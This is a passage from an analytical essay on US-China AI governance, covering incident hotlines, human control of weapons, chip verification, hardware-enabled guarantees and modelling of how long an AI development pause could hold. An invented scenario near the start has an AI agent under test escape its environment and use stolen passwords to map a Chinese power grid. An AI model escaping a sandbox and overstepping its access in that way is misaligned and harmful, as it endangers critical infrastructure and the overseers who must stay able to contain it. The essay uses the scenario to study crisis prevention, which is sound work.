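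The governments could require a first notice, however incomplete, within an hour of confirming an incident, and updates at fixed times. A government that waits until it understands the cause may send its warning too late.

The receiver acknowledges the message, passes it to the people defending the network, asks questions, and holds off retaliation for an agreed period while it checks the facts. Passing the message on is easy to neglect. Norway announced the launch of a research rocket weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. On 25 January 1995 the crew mistook the rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase.

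### An invented case

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds software flaws. During a week of tension over Taiwan, the agent escapes its test environment and uses stolen passwords to enter the control network of an electricity company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite the island. It starts mapping the switches that disconnect substations.

| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
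|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The agent enters the network | The agent enters the network |
| 02:00 | Chinese defenders trace it to American servers and see what looks like preparation for a blackout | They see the same thing, and Beijing asks Washington whether the activity is American |
| 02:30 | Commanders who expect an attack to begin with a blackout disperse their missile launchers | Washington replies that no agency ordered it and that officials are asking companies |
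| 03:30 | American intelligence detects the launchers moving, and Washington raises its own alert | The company finds the agent. Washington sends the server addresses and promises a shutdown by 04:00 |
| 04:00 | The company stops the agent, but nobody in Beijing knows why the activity ended | The activity stops on time, and Chinese engineers check for damage |

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington, because a government that had sent the agent on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an attack at 50%. They think Washington would send such a message after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of attacks, as a cover story. The message alone should lower their estimate to 25%. They might expect both a message and a shutdown at the promised time after 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, since an attacker would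 not want to give up its access. Seeing both would lower their estimate to about 6%.

Silence, by contrast, should raise the estimated probability of an attack to about 88%, because on the same assumptions Washington would send nothing after 10% of accidents and 70% of attacks. An established channel could therefore make a slow government look guilty, even though the most likely reason for silence is that the company hasn't noticed the problem yet. The channel should carry questions as well as warnings for this reason, and "we don't know yet" is a useful reply. In Schelling's model of mutual fear, a state strikes once it thinks an attack by its rival is likely enough, and a good answer at 02:30 would keep that estimate down.

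### What the Cold War agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them how slowly they communicated. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave his cables to a telegraph messenger, who he later recalled praying would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to a Lawfare article that proposes a similar line for AI incidents. The hotline used teleprinters because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

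The line proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft, but without the message they could not have known their purpose. The line was less useful in 1979, when Jimmy Carter protested about the invasion of Afghanistan and Leonid Brezhnev replied with an explanation that Carter considered false.

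The Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971 is the closest model for an AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and risk war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if there was a danger of war. Either could ask the other for information.

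There is little evidence on how much the 1971 agreement helped, because the incidents it covers are rare and often secret. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. The agreement did not cover power stations. In October, Moscow promptly told Washington about an explosion and fire on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda. This suggests that a specific duty to report can change behaviour, though embarrassment over Chernobyl may have mattered as much.

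The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 has the best record. Before it, American and Soviet crews harassed each other dangerously. Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed in 1968 after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the agreement, ships had to stay out of each other's formations and signal their manoeuvres, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, largely out of public view.

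John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The relaxation of tensions in the 1970s probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because relations had been bad for several years by then. The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. The rules barely covered submerged submarines, and a Soviet one collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in 1984. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

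In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. We can't know whether this has prevented a war, but the practice takes little effort and has lasted. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. China has no such agreement with the United States, though it gave Washington some warning of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

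The Cold War record suggests that an AI warning channel would work better for incidents a rival will notice than for those it could miss. A government gains by explaining a missile launch or a moving fleet, because its rival will see it anyway. The same is true of an AI agent inside a foreign power grid. But if a model escapes within its own country or a thief copies its weights, the rival may never find out, and a warning would reveal a weakness. Governments will be tempted to keep such incidents secret, even if they have agreed to report them.

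### When nobody answers

American officials have often failed to reach China in a crisis. In May 1999, after American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused for days to take Bill Clinton's calls, although the two governments had set up a presidential hotline the year before. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to find someone who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, a White House official, said in 2021 that the couple of times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

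China has also cut contact deliberately. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officers have long argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to operate close to China's coast by making such operations less risky. On this view, cutting contact keeps American forces cautious.

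Contact has worked when both sides wanted it. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. Risky military encounters have also varied with political relations. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade, despite rules for such encounters dating from 2014. It reported far fewer after Biden and Xi restored military contacts that November.

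An AI channel would be most valuable in a Taiwan crisis, when China would be most likely to suspend it. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade consultations, so it could end if the tariff truce collapsed. The governments could reduce both risks by giving the channel to a technical duty office and agreeing in advance not to suspend it in a dispute. Regular test messages would help, because they would show before a crisis whether a government had stopped answering.

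Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The Shanghai meeting supports this view, but it took place in the same week as a friendly summit, so it is weaker evidence than a meeting held during a dispute would be.

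### What "human control" rules out

The 2024 statement rules out a machine that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. It doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect missiles, estimate an enemy's intentions, recommend targets or transmit orders. A president could therefore make the final decision based only on software's account of the situation. The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, including those that could destroy nuclear forces, or cyberattacks on the links leaders use to control those forces.

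Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways. The broadest version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Neither country could accept this literally, because both have ships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The second version forbids AI to be autonomous in "major military actions". The narrowest requires a human to be involved before a major operation is launched. Almost every operation in history would pass that test, and so would an offensive that a general orders but in which thousands of drones choose their own targets.

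Existing policies leave the same room for interpretation. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can apply differently to each weapon. At the United Nations, China has described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon that a commander can switch off would fall outside that description even if it chose and killed its targets on its own. The two governments could sincerely endorse human control and still disagree about whether most real weapons meet that standard.

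Compliance is hard to check because human control depends on software and routine. A console where an officer approves each attack can look the same as one where approval is automatic, and a government could change the setting in minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that international limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because checking them would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. It recommends that each country reduce its own risks by starting with uses that allow time for human review and can be isolated if they fail. AI could also strengthen human control in some settings.

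### A human with seconds to decide

People have caught dangerous mistakes when they had time and other evidence. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Each alarm took minutes to resolve. A person with only a few seconds could have done little except accept or reject what the screen showed.

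Human control does not guarantee a good decision, even when the instruments are accurate. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They had a few minutes to identify it while fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

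Speed can also turn approval into a formality. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had often spent about 20 seconds checking each target in Gaza proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Israel's military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers were right, a human was still involved in every decision, so an agreement in Bessent's terms would not have changed anything.

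The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how loosely a government could interpret a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. It was designed to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Once activated, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. Humans would still have made the decision, but with little information beyond the system's indication that their leaders were dead.

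Giving a human only seconds to decide might satisfy the wording of the American and Chinese statements but not their purpose. A better commitment would specify that the human must have evidence from a source independent of the AI, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse. The governments could promise never to launch nuclear weapons on the basis of an AI warning alone. For conventional weapons, they could allow automatic defence against incoming missiles but require a longer human review before attacks on another country's territory.

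Some analysts think the nuclear worry is misplaced. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that machines are unlikely to start a nuclear war soon and that people remain the greater danger. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, notes that when most people consider AI and nuclear weapons, they first think of leaders handing their judgement to a machine. The 2024 statement addresses that fear, but it does much less to reduce the danger from a frightened leader who has full control and bad information.

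### Do these steps reduce danger or replace real limits?

Supporters see warning channels and promises of human control as a start that two suspicious governments can agree on. Bessent presented the channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency", and the consultant George Chen told Sedensky that other countries might follow the precedent. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes summarises, also draws on Cold War crisis contacts. But he warns that one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

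Others want much more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with bans they could all accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's compliance, and finally set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with his last step, an alert system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts their private talks with Trump's public statement that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A president who opposes limits can still cite a hotline as proof that he is dealing with the danger.

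Beijing has its own doubts. Chinese commentators said before the September summit that Washington had sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times (2026)). Washington did tighten them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Limits on AI development might look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead. A warning channel doesn't raise that problem, which helps to explain why China could accept it.

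Real limits were not available in September 2026, since Trump rejected them and China had criticised Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, so small steps were not replacing them. There is also little sign that small steps replaced limits during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within seven weeks of the hotline agreement, and their first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement.

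Better relations probably made both kinds of agreement possible, so the timing doesn't prove that a hotline leads to a treaty. The missile limits also depended on counting launch sites in satellite photographs, and neither Washington nor Beijing can count the other's AI models that way.

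## Verification: how each side can check the other

Verification is the means by which one party checks that the other keeps its commitments. Satellites can photograph data centres as easily as missile silos, but the photographs don't show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, so verification requires more than satellite images. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to copy a rival's methods or plan an attack on its computers. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this risk is why arms control is rare.

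### What there is to check

An agreement might limit the number and location of chips, who uses them, the size of training runs, or what a partner does with a shared model. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that governments could introduce within about a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cover more ambitious checks and expect most of them to need years of research.

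| To check | Works now | Possible in a year or two | Still a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and place of chips | Declarations, shipping records, inspections, satellites, spying | Timed signals from chips, surprise return requests | Chips that stop working outside approved sites |
| Who uses them | Checks on customers and their owners | Audits of the capacity each cloud customer receives | Chips that need a renewable licence to run |
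| Size of training runs | Operators' logs, interviews, power readings | Limits on the links between groups of chips | Chips that count and report their own operations |
| Use of a shared model | Access through the owner's servers, with logs | Encrypted processing on existing chips, with modest security | Models that run only on approved, sealed chips |

### Chips at declared sites

Each government would normally start by listing its data centres and the chips in them, and the other would check the list. Inspectors can do this with a random sample. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as "currently deployable", with labour as the main limit.

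Inspectors can be fooled, however. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. A better test is to switch a chip on and have it answer a challenge using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

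Video inspections cost less, but a cheater could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. The auditor can make this harder by giving the staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so this would cause little disruption. This method suits a supplier and its customers better than it suits rivals, because China is unlikely to agree to hand over its chips this way.

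Timed signals, or "pings", would check a chip's location without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Dubai within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away and is therefore not in China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

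The method can't track a chip that is still in its crate, and a thief who extracts the key can install it on another machine near the server. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University study from September 2026, concludes that pings backed by physical inspections are the most practical option and would produce useful leads, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that an independent body run the servers. Rivals would need one, since China would not accept a reading from a server that Nvidia controls.

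American law may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that by 9 December negotiators had put language from the act into the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed the bill.

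The committee's version lets the department choose "periodic" audits instead of pings. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice.

### Hidden data centres

Even a perfect count of declared chips proves little if a government keeps others in secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect verification to fail first at finding these secret chips. Satellites can pick out a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit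 in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, and inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see them.

Using sales records, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They add that a determined government might still hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Whistleblowers and spies would then be the best hope of finding it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well.

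How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit the governments choose. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. At the speed of the Swiss Apertus project, 10,000 hidden chips would need about ten years to reach the highest limit and four days to reach the lowest. The strictest agreements would therefore be by far the hardest to police. Better training methods also let developers do more with less compute, which will push governments towards lower limits.

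### Users and training runs

Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors compare how much capacity a cloud company has given each customer with that customer's business, to learn who uses the chips.

Measuring training runs means accounting for chip-hours. The operator logs every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator shows that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run. This leaves little room for error. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can't account for 2% of them, that leaves 17.5 million, about as many as Britain's Isambard-AI would need to train GPT-4.

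Inspectors could test the log by rerunning a random part of a declared job and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code, and none exists. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but would have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for a model's written answers but too slow for a large training run. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But developers are getting better at training over slow links, so the limits would have to tighten over time.

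The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't establish that they are doing only permitted work, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. It would also restrict some AI research, because better methods can advance AI without extra chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can do such research and that they need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor both the researchers and their compute. The paper also predicts that AI will take over much of this research.

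### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a function built into or around a chip that enforces or proves a limit on its use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a general-purpose version that could take the place of an inspector whom both sides trust. It has four parts:

1. **The enclosure.** The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a small second processor inside a tamper-proof case.
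2. **The guarantee processor.** Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can read the instructions, encrypt the data and sign statements about the work. It could certify, for instance, that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train without revealing the exact number.
3. **The rules.** The governments can stop at certified statements, or they can write rules that the guarantee processor enforces. Both sign each new version of the rules with their own cryptographic keys, and the processor rejects any version that lacks a signature. It could also block the chip if the owner fails to install an update every three months or so.
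4. **The response to tampering.** If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip and disable it for good. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it from a distance.

Suppose Britain wants to run an American company's model on chips in Britain. The British device first sends a signed statement that it is intact and running the agreed rules. The company encrypts the weights so that only this device can unlock them. A British official sends an encrypted question, and the device decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer. This hides the question from the company and the weights from the official. The company could also make the access irrevocable, so Washington could not cut it off in a trade dispute. The same arrangement would protect weights in a data centre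 in Abu Dhabi.

The device would not stop a user from training a cheaper model on the original model's answers, a practice known as distillation. It also cannot detect a user's intentions. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a search for flaws in a computer network looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

The rules could forbid any group of chips from performing more than 10²⁶ operations to train one model without a licence from both governments. A laboratory that wanted to exceed that limit would submit its plan. If both governments agreed, each would sign a licence that named the chips and set an expiry date and a maximum number of operations. The guarantee processors would check the signatures, add up the operations across the whole cluster and stop the run at the maximum.

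Each government could thus veto the other's most advanced projects. Either government could also refuse to sign a routine update, and chips that require one would then stop working after three months. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a permanent set of basic rules as a fallback for such disputes.

### Objections to the hardware

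Aarne and Petrie think the security might add an illustrative 5% to the cost of each chip, or 10% if two countries each supply a duplicate set of parts. On the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, every 5% could add up to about $1 billion. That is affordable if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but no company will pay it voluntarily.

The complete system does not exist, and Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and reliable rules to take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras around a whole rack of servers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design, not yet a working system, that would build thousands of small security blocks into each new chip so that an attacker could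 not defeat the system at a single point.

Beijing would suspect that any chip designed by an American company had a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals either design the parts together or each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. They also suggest taking apart one chip in every thousand. That would give a 63% chance of detecting sabotage if 1,000 chips were affected, but only a 0.1% chance if one were, and one may be enough to steal a model.

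**Chips already sold.** Millions of chips have no such protection. Owners of recent models might add location checks through a software update, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many older chips lack the necessary firmware. A cheat could combine these older chips with newer, registered ones to exceed a limit unnoticed. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and have those buyers rent remote access instead, because chips are easier to find when they are in a few large data centres.

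Military systems would be even harder to verify. A guarantee processor could certify the software in a drone, but nobody has a good way to stop an army from swapping the chip once a war begins. The American and Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear weapons has the same problem. For now, location checks and encrypted model access look worth building because companies want them anyway. A mutual veto over training runs would require more political agreement than Washington and Beijing have shown.

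### How long a pause could hold

Catching a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development, one ahead of the other. The leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Compute doubles every six months, even during the pause.

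The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month, but it slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped. Several of these inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

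The countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months and continue work on safety. Gan gives each possible outcome a value in arbitrary units:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the agreement while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other side discovers a breach in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. For a country with a chance *p* of being caught, the expected payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* reaches about 32%.

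The chance of discovering a breach depends on how closely the countries monitor each other and on how long they have. If monitoring would expose a breach at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of exposing it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To reach the 32% needed to deter cheating, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* units, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is therefore possible only if *w* is at least 6.89 months. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would take away more than either country gains from the agreement.

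At the start, *w* is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up, so the condition holds easily. But both countries keep adding chips. A follower that cheats in month 18 has eight times its starting compute, which makes its own research almost three times as fast in the model. The visible gap has not changed, but the follower now needs only 7.1 months to catch up. That time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

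The date moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
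| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The example sets the value of control at 4. With a value of 6, Gan's formulas give a last date of about month 12, and with a value of 3, about month 30. The results also depend on the risks governments perceive. If they believed the scenario's own estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach. Its threat to restart would then not be credible, and cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

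The follower in the standard example is also weaker than China. Its own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while China has about a seventh of the United States' compute. If China used its chips as well as the United States does and started six months behind, Gan's results for followers with more compute imply that cooperation would end between months 2.5 and 8.

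In this model, the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating would still let a country that did cheat succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2 units, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. "Success" here means overtaking the paused leader, which may not be decisive. In one version of the model, the follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting.

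Month 18.9 is therefore no guide to how long a real treaty would last. But in all of Gan's tests, a pause becomes harder to police while compute keeps growing. The time to respond would stop shrinking if the agreement froze each country's stock of chips as well as its research, a remedy that Gan's model doesn't include. Governments could check new supplies fairly well because TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, only three companies make the memory that advanced chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

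### Leaving an agreement that limits AI

A government that can leave an agreement openly has less reason to cheat, but its partner must plan for its departure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews major arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none defines what success would end it. Most do cover early withdrawal. Several nuclear treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

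Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on training compute. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, such as progress against rogue AI and misuse. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave early for extraordinary reasons, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is short compared with other treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and about 70% of the 86 agreements in one survey require more than four months. But a longer notice period could trap members in an agreement that no longer protected them, and Finke expects governments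 that feel trapped to cheat. That seems right, although Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up.

A notice period for withdrawal builds trust only if inspections continue until it ends. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, when it suspended an earlier withdrawal. An AI agreement should require the departing country to keep its declared chips under observation during the notice period, since four months of unobserved training would defeat the purpose of giving notice. Ending work under an ordinary technology MoU does far less harm.

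The length of the agreement also matters. In Gan's standard example, a pause of up to about 26 months would have no dangerous final period. When monitoring becomes too expensive, at month 18.9, under seven months would remain, which is too short for the follower to catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts. The model does not count the smaller gains that cheating could still bring. Even so, two-year terms that governments renew after checking each other's compute look safer than Finke's five years. But they would also give companies more chances to lobby against renewal and to stockpile chips in the hope that the limit will lapse.

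Hardware could make it harder to leave an agreement. If chips run only under rules that both governments have signed, neither government can lift the restrictions on its existing chips by announcing its withdrawal. A country that makes its own chips could still build unrestricted ones, but that would take time and others might notice. Smaller countries may welcome this arrangement because it constrains powerful countries, but powerful countries are unlikely to accept it for the same reason.

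### Checks for allies and checks for rivals

Allies and commercial partners need much less verification. A supplier mainly wants to know that its chips have stayed where it sent them and that customers are who they claim to be, as in the conditions the United States once attached to exports to the Gulf. Records, customer checks, pings and an occasional visit will catch most careless or greedy buyers. These checks don't have to catch everyone, because the supplier can stop the next shipment, sue, or ask the host country's police for help. Petrie and colleagues accept that simple checks could make their hardware unnecessary where governments already trust each other.

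Rivals must assume that a whole state is trying to deceive them, with forged serial numbers, fake video and stolen keys. No single method would be enough, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend layered checks, with cheap continuous monitoring that triggers video calls and then visits. Rivals also need to search outside declared sites. In the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed its secret weapons programme.

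Rival governments would also insist on equal treatment. The United States inspects chips in the Gulf without letting Emirati officials inspect data centres in Virginia, but China would demand the same access it gave. Most American data centres belong to companies that would be very reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. A 1987 missile treaty offers a precedent for limited access. American inspectors lived outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia until 2001, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They monitored what left the factories but did not have free access to the production lines. Inspectors at a chip factory or data centre could likewise count what goes in and out.

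The United States and China could try out the technology on a small scale. They could equip one modest data centre with chips that engineers from both countries had examined, and use it to test each other's models without revealing the weights or the test questions. Petrie and colleagues think even a few prototype devices would be enough for such exercises. Neither government would have to accept any limits, and a fault found in a test would do much less harm than the same fault found after signing a treaty.

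## Whether sharing AI capability with one state destabilises relations with others

China cares about inspecting American data centres partly because it fears what the United States and its partners might do with them. The United States has opened its supercomputers to Japan, allowed chip exports to Abu Dhabi and adopted common submarine-hunting software with Australia and Britain. Each step makes a partner more capable, and China has to guess how the partner will use the extra capability.

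### The case against coalitions and the case for them

In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder applied the security dilemma to alliances. Firm backing keeps an ally loyal, but it may lead a shared adversary to arm itself or find allies of its own.

Sharing AI with one state could do more to destabilise relations with others if a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build AI far beyond human ability defeats its own purpose, because a rival that expects to lose everything has reason to speed up or attack. The physicist Max Tegmark has made a similar case against a coalition of democracies entering such a race, warning that the winner would probably lose control of the AI. Both arguments are about racing in general, but helping an ally looks much like racing from outside the alliance.

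Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the opposing view in a 2024 essay, arguing that democracies should secure their supply chains, deny their adversaries chips and use AI to gain military superiority. Meanwhile, they would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for support, until even their worst adversaries were better off accepting than competing. Belfield would also use chips as an incentive. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. His proposed joint project among allies would start with a pilot and end with agreements with adversaries.

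American officials talk more about winning than about bargaining. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, who runs the main American coalition on AI, called for "a comprehensive victory across three critical fronts": innovation, market share and supply chains. A rival state that believes him has little reason to show restraint.

Both sides of this debate can cite NATO's missile decision of December 1979. The alliance agreed to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and, on the same day, offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. That same month, some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. Four years later, the two superpowers agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles of that type. The deployment probably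 gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, but the treaty also depended on a change of Soviet leader, and Europe went through a dangerous period first.

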